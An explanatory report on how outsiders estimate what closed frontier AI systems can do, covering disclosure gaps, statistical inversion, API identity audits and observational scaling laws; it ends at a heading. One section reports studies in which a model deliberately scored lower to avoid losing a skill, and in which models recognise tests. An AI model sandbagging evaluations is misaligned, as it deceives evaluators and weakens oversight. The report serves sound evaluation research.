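# Estimating what a frontier AI system can do from outside the company that built it

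## What outsiders can see and what they want to know

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to many of these systems but keep most facts about them private, including how large they are, what went into training them, and in some cases whether a stronger one already exists. Regulators, independent testers and forecasters who want these facts have to estimate them from published test scores, a system's answers, its prices and response times, and less direct evidence such as usage records, company revenue and employment.

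These estimates range from good to little better than guesses, depending largely on how strongly the visible signal responds to the hidden quantity and what else affects the signal.

### One closed model

OpenAI's flagship model in May 2025 was o3. Newer models have long since replaced it, but it is still a convenient example because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked OpenAI's disclosures about it against 100 yes-or-no indicators. The index did the same for the flagship models of twelve other companies.

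A model like o3 is a trained network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and it builds an answer by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next token is. o3 is a closed model because OpenAI does not let anyone download its parameters, whereas anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Customers use o3 through a chat product or through an API, which lets their own programs send text and receive answers at a price per token. Both give access to a system, which is the model together with the instructions, tools, safeguards and routing around it. The difference between a model and a system affects comparisons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on a widely cited index and notes that the scores for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for deployed systems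 with fallbacks, so each score may not belong to a single model.

Most of what OpenAI publishes about o3 concerns rules, safeguards and results. It met all five indicators on protections for people who build on the model, four of five on safeguards inside the model and three of five on risks. It met only one of the four capability indicators, by publishing results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The other three required it to disclose a list of the abilities that late-stage training targeted, the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and the overlap between test questions and training data.

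Any paying customer can also measure the system herself. She can ask it her own questions, count the tokens on the bill, time how long the first token takes and how fast the rest arrive, and repeat the tests next month. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens.

On o3, OpenAI met none of the nine indicators on computing resources, none of the five on properties of the training data and none of the four on the model itself. A company can score zero on an indicator despite disclosing part of the required information. For example, the indicator on basic properties requires size, architecture and input types, so a company that gives only two of the three gets no credit. Still, nine of the thirteen companies earned the point for naming who supplied their computing power, and OpenAI did not. OpenAI also did not disclose the model's training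 compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP. For scale, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship in 2024.

### Three different targets

People who ask how advanced a closed model is may want to know how it was built, what the released system can do, or what the company has and has not released. These questions need different evidence, and answering one does little to answer the others.

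Construction covers total parameters, the share of them active for each token, training compute and data. The company's files contain the correct answers, which outsiders lack.

Released capability is what a released system can do when a user prompts it well and gives it the right tools. Nobody has a record of this. The OECD, in presenting its own scales for AI capability, claims that even developers do not understand what their systems can currently do. The claim is strongly worded, but it implies that an outsider with good tests need not know much less than the company. Observed behaviour is a poor substitute for such tests, because a failure may come from a missing tool, a vague request or a safeguard. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Mozilla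 puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, using data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

Unreleased capability is the hardest to assess because outsiders cannot test it. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises a worry of Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, that a company far ahead of its rivals could sell products slightly better than theirs and keep its most capable systems secret, since companies decide when to announce scores and usually do so at release. That scenario is hypothetical, but companies have already restricted access to models in milder ways. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and in November OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's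 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). The public knew that these two models existed, but it cannot count on knowing about every unreleased model.

How a model is built and what it can do are only loosely related. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, reached comparable results on several benchmarks. The report credits this to pruning, deduplicating and curating its training data. Anyone who inferred the two models' relative sizes from those scores would have been far off, though Grok 4 may well be stronger on other benchmarks.

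### The causal chain

The same sequence of causes underlies every method. Training inputs (chips, data and researchers' work) produce a model, whose capabilities depend partly on how it is equipped. The company deploys some of these capabilities, people use them, and that use eventually shows in revenue, jobs and output. Wan and colleagues sort their indicators in a similar order, from upstream resources through the model to downstream use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it has measurable effects on society.

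An analyst sees a score, a price or a sales figure and works backward along this causal chain to estimate what produced it. This is difficult because, at each link, factors unrelated to what the analyst is trying to estimate also affect the result.

- *From inputs to capability.* Sarma and colleagues point out that input levels do not uniquely determine capability. Data quality and training methods matter too, as the OLMo case suggests.
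- *From capability to score.* A model may have met the test questions in training. None of the thirteen companies discloses how often this happened.
- *From capability to deployment.* Law and company policy come in. By 12 June 2026 the US government had barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and on 30 June it lifted the ban, NDTV reports. Foreign use of the model in those weeks would have been a terrible guide to what it could do.
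- *From deployment to use.* Price, habit, marketing and a default place in somebody else's software all raise or lower use.
- *From use to economic effect.* Here the extra cause is mostly delay. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may not carry over. An analyst who does not know the lag does not know which year's models the current employment figures reflect.

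Signals close to the target have fewer unrelated causes to account for, but they are not always better. Companies choose which benchmark scores to publish and can train on the questions, deliberately or not. Many other things affect revenue, but it is not open to that particular distortion.

### Calibrate and invert

Most of the methods share one procedure. The analyst collects a calibration set, meaning models for which both the visible signal and the hidden quantity are known. These are usually open-weight models. She fits a relation between the two, measures the signal on the closed model, and reads the relation backwards. In the simplest case, with signal *s* and hidden quantity *h*, the fit is

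*s* = *a* + *b* · *h* + *e*

where *a* and *b* come from the calibration set and *e* stands for everything else that moves the signal. Inverting it gives the estimate (*s* − *a*) / *b*. The error in that estimate is *e* / *b*, so the slope *b* matters as much as the noise.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable models, estimates training compute when developers don't disclose it. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch prefers to calculate it from hardware and usage patterns, or by counting operations from the architecture and the training data. Where neither is feasible, it can compare the model's benchmark performance with that of models whose compute is known. Outsiders can use other signals in a similar way. For example, the number of obscure facts a model recalls is a clue to its size.

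An invented example shows what the slope does. Suppose that an analyst has two tests and has fitted each to a set of open-weight models, with *N* standing for billions of parameters:

- shallow test: score = 30 + 4 · log₁₀(*N*)
- steep test: score = −10 + 20 · log₁₀(*N*)

A closed model scores 40 on both tests. On the shallow test, log₁₀(*N*) = (40 − 30) / 4 = 2.5, so *N* is about 316 billion. The steep test gives the same number. But the score could be slightly off, for example because of an unlucky draw of questions or unusually good training data.

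| | Shallow test | Steep test |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in score per tenfold increase in size | 4 points | 20 points |
| Estimate from a score of 40 | 316 billion | 316 billion |
| Range if the score is off by 2 points | 100 billion to 1 trillion | 251 to 398 billion |
| Range if the score is off by 4 points | 32 billion to 3.2 trillion | 200 to 501 billion |

If the known models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points, the bottom row is roughly a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value for a new model 95 times in 100. On the shallow test, this interval spans a factor of 100, so reporting only "316 billion" would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

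The interval in the table is also too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in *a* and *b*, which were estimated from a limited number of models. (If the slope cannot be statistically distinguished from zero, an interval that includes this uncertainty is unbounded.) The interval is also valid only if the closed model follows the same relation as the known ones. Suppose the largest model in the calibration set had 100 billion parameters. The estimate of 316 billion would then be an extrapolation, and the relation may bend beyond the largest known model. A model from a company with better data than the makers of open models would also depart from the relation, in a direction that the scatter among open models does not reveal. No formula for the interval accounts for these departures, so the analyst has to judge how similar the closed model is to the known ones.

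### Lower bounds, rankings and point estimates

A lower bound on what a system can do doesn't require the full procedure, because one good observation is enough. If a system completes a task under proper supervision and could not have memorised the solution, it can do at least that much, whereas a failure is only weak evidence that it can't do the task. A company's best system is also at least as capable as the ones it sells.

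Ranking models by a hidden quantity requires a signal that rises with that quantity and that other causes affect about equally across the models. It doesn't require knowing how fast the signal rises. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, PYMNTS reports. That result orders two released systems on one mixture of tests, but it doesn't show how far apart they are or which company has the stronger model in-house. Close rankings are also unreliable. If a second invented model scored 42 on the shallow test, its estimated size would be 1 trillion parameters, about three times that of the first. With independent errors of the size assumed above and no other information, the probability that the second model is actually larger would be only about three in four.

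A point estimate, finally, needs the slope, the scatter and a case for similarity, and without an interval it is close to useless.

The kind of estimate outsiders need depends on what they will use it for. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability can often act on a lower bound, which is enough to show that some system has passed a threshold. Rules that set the threshold in training compute require an estimate of that compute. Sarma and colleagues grant that such inputs are comparatively easy to observe and administer, but call them a crude measure that invites gaming and is often proprietary or hard to verify. Policy makers also want to check what technology leaders claim, which is a stated purpose of the OECD scales. The ratings on those scales date from November 2024, so they are out of date for current systems. Evaluators, who test systems independently, may need only a ranking to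 decide what to test first, but they also need to know which system they are testing. Forecasters need the most data, because fitting a trend takes point estimates for many models on one scale. A bias that is equal for all the models shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but a bias that grows from year to year changes the slope and can't be distinguished from progress.

Outside estimates may be a poor substitute for disclosure when the question is how much of AI research AI systems already carry out. Sarma and colleagues expect inference from indirect signals to be "far less reliable" here than monitoring inside the companies. They offer no measurement to support this, and language models drafted most of their text under human review, so it counts as an informed opinion, though it seems very likely to be right.

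### How much developers disclose

The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced most of their criteria. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 derive from older ones and only 9 are unchanged. The set of companies also changed, and seven firms submitted reports about themselves, down from fourteen the year before. Specific facts that a company once disclosed and later withheld are better evidence of a retreat from transparency. For example, AI21 Labs, whose 2024 compute figure appears above, did not disclose training compute in 2025.

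In the 2025 edition, twelve of the thirteen companies publish capability evaluations, two publish the code and prompts that would let others repeat them, and none reports how much the evaluations overlap with training data. Only IBM and the enterprise developer Writer disclose the compute of their final training run. Six companies, among them OpenAI, Google and xAI, meet none of the indicators on the model itself, and no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship. Companies are therefore most open about capability evaluations, where a good score helps to sell the product, and least open about the two ends of the causal chain, what goes into a model and how much people use it.

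More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though it measures something slightly different. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, graded nine companies in six categories, including information sharing. No company received an A in any category. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, NDTV reports.

Scores in the 2025 edition ran from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Wan and colleagues conclude from these wide differences that secrecy mostly reflects a company's own priorities rather than industry-wide pressures. That seems right but incomplete. IBM puts the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models, with 8 billion parameters, at 10 million dollars, and a company at the frontier presumably has more to lose by describing its methods.

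The worst thing about these gaps for outside estimation is that they are concentrated among the largest models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld the figures for several of their most resource-intensive models. Wan and colleagues also find that developers disclose least about the models with the highest estimated training compute. Outsiders therefore have fewer models to calibrate their estimates against at the high end, and the models that people most want to know about are at or beyond the limit of the available data.

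## Checking which system is answering

Before measuring a system, an analyst has to establish which system is answering her. At first, she has only the model name in her request. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on auditing hosted models, points out that such names are only claims, not backed by cryptographic proof.

The name may not identify exactly which system is answering. A service may route requests among several models, or hand some of them to a fallback model, as the deployed systems in Mozilla's comparison do. It may serve a quantized copy, whose parameters are stored at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time. The system may also change without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their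 peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Open-weight models have the same problem. Large ones are expensive to run, so analysts often measure them through an API, and many companies may offer the same model. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of these services, counts each provider's offering of a model as an endpoint and lists 19 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. If an endpoint in the calibration set serves the wrong model, the analyst pairs a known size with a signal from a different model, and the error carries through her fit into her estimates for closed models.

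### Comparing two sets of answers

An analyst who has a trusted reference, such as an open-weight model she runs herself, can send the same prompts to the reference and to the API and compare the answers. The comparison has to be statistical, because language models choose tokens partly at random and individual answers will differ even when both are the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample test. In this test, *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that *P* and *Q* are equal on all the test prompts, and the alternative is that they differ on at least one.

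The test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It requires a measure of similarity, *k*, between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. Then

MMD = (average *k* within *P*) + (average *k* within *Q*) − 2 · (average *k* between *P* and *Q*)

If the API serves the reference model, answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from a single source do, and the MMD is zero apart from sampling noise. Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word answer, and the reference model replies "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two answers from the API match with probability 0.5, and an answer from the reference model matches one from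 the API with probability 0.5. The MMD is then 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.18.

To see whether chance could produce such a value, the analyst pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one. She rejects equality if the p-value is below a threshold she chose beforehand.

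Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had quantized or watermarked themselves (a watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median probability of detecting a real difference, known as the test's power, was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

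A rejection shows that the API's answers follow a different distribution from the reference. The cause could be quantization, a watermark, a hidden instruction, a faulty setting or another model altogether. A rejection also does not mean the endpoint is much worse. On a coding benchmark, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. If the test does not reject, the analyst may have collected too few answers to detect a difference.

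A more awkward problem is that honest providers do not all run a model in the same way. Some add default instructions or penalise repeated words, and both change the answers. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, cites a study in which a hidden added prompt made Gao and colleagues' test reject honest models 67% of the time. Loosening the test has its own cost. When the firm TokenRhythm Technologies, in *API-TAIL* (2026), set the threshold high enough for honest variation to pass, the same test had no power to catch a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The firm's own method caught its main test cases with a power between 0.33 and 1.00, but it requires the claimed model's weights. (The firm also adapted the rival test itself, so the comparison deserves some caution.)

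A closed model has to be checked against the company's own API, either by comparing a reseller with that API or by comparing the API with itself at an earlier date. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini with the official APIs. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a medical benchmark through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Published scores may also be affected, because the study linked 17 such services to 187 academic papers.

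### Identifying the model

If the answers don't match the reference, or there is no reference, the analyst can look for the known model whose answers are most similar. Asking the system for its name is a poor method. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that several models claimed to be ChatGPT or GPT-4, usually because their developers had trained them on other models' output. A provider can also use a hidden instruction to tell the system what name to give.

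LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues, sends eight queries that tend to draw distinctive replies, such as questions about who made the model and requests it ought to refuse. A trained classifier compares the replies with those of known models. It identified the correct one of 42 model versions 95.3% of the time, even though the test used hidden instructions that were absent from the training data. With three queries, accuracy was about 90%. For models left out of training and later added to its library of known models, accuracy was 81.2%. Modified models are much harder to identify. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on derived models, the tool ranked the correct parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

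Parikh's more recent method needs no trained classifier. He asks for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell" and counts how often each model gives each word. A model that gives "petrichor" where most others give "lavender" tends to give it again, so new answers are evidence for whichever model was most likely to give them. In an invented example, one model gave "petrichor" in six of eight samples, another never did, and all the models together gave 19 different answers. After Parikh's correction for unseen answers, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. Using forty answers, the method identified the right one of 94 models 92.5% of the time.

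Parikh then checked 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost certainly Google's Gemma 4, since it gave that name and the bills matched Gemma 4's token counts on every message. The two audits measured different things, so four mismatches in 96 can't be compared directly with 11 in 31. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, and 22 of the 96 differed from their peers, though 18 of those were still recognisably the claimed model. Outright substitution therefore seems rare on that marketplace, while differences in how providers run a model are common.

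Token bills show some of these differences. A one-line question is billed as 12 input tokens on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 on xAI's Grok 4.7, so either xAI or OpenRouter adds more than 1,200 tokens of text to every message. But a normal bill doesn't rule out added context, since GPT-5.5 stated the correct date although its bill showed no extra tokens.

Fingerprinting can only identify models already in the library, which is its main weakness for someone studying the frontier. It will identify a new model as the most similar one in the library unless the analyst also checks how close the match is.

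### Compressed copies and silent changes

Quantization is harder to detect than substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Benchmarks did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Model equality testing caught quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, far below the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because that median also covers 4-bit copies and watermarked models.

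Newer tests may do better. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) claim more statistical power from the same number of queries. But the choice of prompt seems to matter a lot. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one kind of request exposed a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model and another did not. Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities a much stronger signal than text, but the provider has to supply them and the analyst needs a reference copy of the model.

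If a compressed copy of a model scores almost the same as the original, mistaking it for the original has little effect on an estimate of capability. The mistake matters more when estimating the model's size from its speed or price, because compression makes a model faster and cheaper to run.

An analyst studying a closed model usually needs to know whether it is still the system they measured last week. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this differs from telling models apart, because the provider may regard the endpoint as the same model throughout. To detect changes, Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum. The model then normally returns the same token every time, but at a tie it varies between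 the two. Even a tiny change to the model's parameters tends to break the tie, so that only one of the tokens still appears.

Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's changelog, which recorded that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year. In a larger survey, only about three-quarters of endpoints had prompts the method could use. A detected change also doesn't show whether the system became better or worse.

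### Settings and surrounding software

Sampling settings, which govern how a system picks tokens from the model's probabilities, can also shift scores. Top-*k* sampling limits the choice to the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Repeated answers to one prompt can reveal these limits. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, when repeatedly asked to roll a twenty-sided die, gave only 14 of the 20 numbers.

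If the model considered all 20 answers equally likely, *p* would be about 0.7. Ippolito and colleagues instead used probabilities from GPT-3 models and estimated 0.79, while three other prompts gave estimates of 0.74 to 0.86. To tell top-*k* from top-*p* sampling, they compare prompts with very different numbers of plausible answers. A fixed *k* limits both prompts to the same number of distinct answers, while top-*p* allows a different number for each. They could not verify the result for ChatGPT, and stored answers or routing between models can produce similar limits.

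Reasoning settings vary between endpoints too. In Parikh's audit, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on no calls at three, and on 38% of calls at the remaining one.

The harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions, can make an even larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is the right one for ranking models, but 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do when it is well equipped.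 An analyst who compared an older model's score on the standard harness with Astra's 99.9% would mistake the effect of a software change for progress in the model.

### Why observed performance is a lower bound

The standard score understated what Astra could do. Refusals and weak prompts also make scores understate a system's ability. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and refuses 12. If refusals count as errors, it scores 70%, but its true ability could be anywhere up to 82%. Refusals also bias estimates of a model's size from the facts it recalls. Better instructions, more tools and more time to reason can bring the score closer to the system's true ability. The analyst should choose the best set-up on one set of questions and report the score on another, because otherwise a lucky choice inflates the result.

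Models can also underperform deliberately. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models a multiplication test and a document that could show them they would lose their arithmetic skills if they scored highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when the incentive favoured a high score. A model would need to recognise an ordinary test before it could deliberately underperform on it unprompted. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models were much better than chance at recognising tests, though less reliable than people. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured how often deliberate failure lowers ordinary benchmark scores.

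Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could push scores up by recognising benchmark questions and sending only those to the full model, while a cheaper model answers all other questions. The score would then be accurate for the named model but too high for the service that customers use.

### What to record before measuring

- The exact model name and version, the provider, the region, and the date and time.
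- The declared numerical precision and the maximum length of input.
- The temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning setting and output limit, with a note of any that the provider fixes or hides.
- The instructions, tools and harness, including their versions.
- The billed input and output tokens for one short, fixed message.
- The rule for scoring refusals, errors and fallbacks, with a plan to keep every raw answer.
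- Answers to a fixed set of identification questions, to repeat when the measurement ends.

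## Observational scaling laws

Once an analyst knows which system she is measuring, the easiest evidence to get is the scores that other people have already published. These scores often leave out the task she cares about. For example, she may know how a closed model does on exam questions and short programming exercises, but want to know how well it would carry out long tasks as an agent with tools. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predict the missing score from the published ones, using about 100 existing models instead of training new ones. Their method also converts a closed model's scores into an amount of training compute, though that number is easy to misread.

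### From compute to capabilities

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's error, *E*, to its training compute, *C*. Within one family of models, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2,

log(*E*) = *α* + *β* · log(*C*)

where *β* is negative because more compute means fewer errors. A developer trains a few small models, estimates *α* and *β*, and reads off the error of a larger one. Benchmark scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so researchers who predict them usually replace the straight line with an S-shaped logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

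Outsiders can't fit this law for a closed model because they don't know *C*. For an open-weight model, a common approximation of *C* is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published the parameter count or the token count for GPT-4.

Borrowing *α* and *β* from an open family doesn't solve the problem, because families differ enormously in what they get out of their compute. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, the largest BLOOM model took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 31% on MMLU, the broad knowledge test. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 58% with a seventeenth of the compute. (The comparison flatters Phi-2 somewhat, since it leaves out the compute that went into generating synthetic training data.)

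Ruan and colleagues therefore put a few general capabilities between compute and scores. Each model has three capability values, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. Its score on a standard benchmark *i*, measured from the average score on that benchmark, is a weighted sum of them:

*B*ᵢ = *γ*ᵢ₁ · *S*₁ + *γ*ᵢ₂ · *S*₂ + *γ*ᵢ₃ · *S*₃

The weights differ between benchmarks but are the same for every model. Compute raises each capability at a rate that depends on the family, *f*:

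*S* = *θ*_f · log(*C*) + *ν*_f

A harder task, such as working as an agent, depends on the same capabilities through the logistic curve:

*Y* = σ(*β*₁ · *S*₁ + *β*₂ · *S*₂ + *β*₃ · *S*₃ + *α*)

Compute and family appear only in the equation for *S*, so an analyst doesn't need to know how OpenAI or Anthropic built a closed model. The analyst can work out the model's capabilities from its benchmark scores, and its performance on the harder task from those capabilities.

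### Fitting the law

The analyst starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each standard benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families, and eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. Less than 1% of the cells were empty, and the researchers first filled these with each benchmark's average. They then summarised the table with a single component, replaced their guesses with the values that the component implied, and repeated these two steps until the guesses stopped changing.

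Principal component analysis then extracts the capabilities. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and three components explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while the others give more weight to mathematics and code. Ruan and colleagues call the three "general", "reasoning" and "programming" capability, but they chose these names after looking at the weights, and the calculation does not guarantee that a component corresponds to one real ability.

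The last step is to estimate the *β*s and *α* by regression, using models whose scores on the harder task are known. Ruan and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to weaker models and using it to predict the scores of stronger ones. By default, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested it on the other 30. They also computed the components from the weaker models alone, so that the fit used no information about the test models.

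They checked the equation for compute separately by plotting the first component against log compute. Within families that used a consistent training recipe, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variance (*R*² above 0.9). This is weaker evidence than the *R*² suggests, because many families have only three to five models, and a line through so few rising points can fit well even if the true relation is curved.

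An analyst with a small budget doesn't have to evaluate every model on the new task. Ruan and colleagues chose 12 of the 47 models using a formula that minimises the regression's expected error, and the predictions were about as accurate as with all 47. Choosing models at random gave much less accurate predictions, even with more models.

### Predicting GPT-4's agent score

AgentBench is a set of tasks that require a model to act over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate law for it on instruction-tuned models, using scores on seven standard benchmarks as inputs. They held out the top tenth of models on AgentBench, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Multiplying the component weights by the regression weights gives one weight per benchmark, so anyone can repeat the prediction by hand.

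The scores below are the ones they collected for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, except for the GSM8K score of 0.9, which is an assumption. The assumption hardly matters here because GSM8K's weight is small.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-4's score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.864 | 2.34 | 2.022 |
| ARC-C | common sense | 0.963 | 0.82 | 0.790 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.953 | 0.32 | 0.305 |
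| Winogrande | common sense | 0.875 | 0.54 | 0.473 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 0.590 | 0.60 | 0.354 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 0.9 | −0.42 | −0.378 |
| HumanEval | programming | 0.872 | 2.63 | 2.293 |

The products add up to 5.86. Subtracting the fitted constant, 6.37, leaves −0.51, which the logistic function turns into 0.375. Adjusting for the lowest possible score (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.375) gives a predicted AgentBench score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ruan and colleagues report that the held-out models scored close to their predictions, even though the models used for the fit had scored more than ten points lower.

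Scores on the benchmarks in the regression rise and fall together, so weight can move from one benchmark to another with little effect on the fit. The negative weight on GSM8K therefore doesn't mean that skill at mathematics makes a model a worse agent. The large weight on HumanEval is also only suggestive evidence for Ruan and colleagues' claim that programming ability drives agent performance.

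The input scores are also a problem for closed models. Ruan and colleagues evaluated open models under one protocol, but for GPT and Claude they mostly had to use scores that OpenAI and Anthropic had published from their own set-ups.

### Equivalent compute

The same calculation can express a closed model's capability as the amount of compute a reference family would have needed to match it on a given task. Ruan and colleagues call this amount equivalent FLOPs and use Llama 2 as the reference. The analyst can't recover the model's true *C* because she doesn't know *θ* and *ν* for the closed family.

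Let *P* be the sum before the logistic function, −0.51 in the example. The compute of the Llama 2 models is public, so the analyst can fit *P* = *w* · log₁₀(*C*) + *b* to them and invert it:

log₁₀(equivalent *C*) = (*P* − *b*) / *w*

For AgentBench, *w* is 1 and *b* is −5.52, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4's equivalent compute is then 10^5.01 units, or about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 120 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. As a check, the formula puts the chat version of Llama 2 70B between 4 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever its score on GSM8K. The true figure, 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, is in that range.

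The 10²⁶ FLOP figure depends on which agent benchmark is used, so it can't be taken as an estimate of the compute OpenAI actually used to train GPT-4. Ruan and colleagues also published a formula for AgentBoard, another set of agent tasks, and applying it to the same GPT-4 scores gives about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifteen times as much. The results differ because the AgentBoard formula puts more weight on GSM8K and HumanEval, where GPT-4 was especially far ahead of Llama 2.

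The reference line is also fitted to only three Llama 2 models, whose compute spans a factor of ten, and GPT-4 lies far beyond the largest. If the true slope for AgentBench were 10% lower than the fitted one, with the line still passing through the middle of the Llama 2 data, GPT-4's equivalent compute would double.

Equivalent compute is useful for comparing closed models on one task, on a scale that is easier to interpret than a raw score. To estimate how much compute was actually used to train a closed model, the analyst also needs to know how efficiently its family turns compute into capability, which can't be determined from the benchmark scores. For example, if OpenAI got five times as much out of each operation as Meta did with Llama 2, the AgentBench figure would imply training compute of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

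### Tests on stronger models

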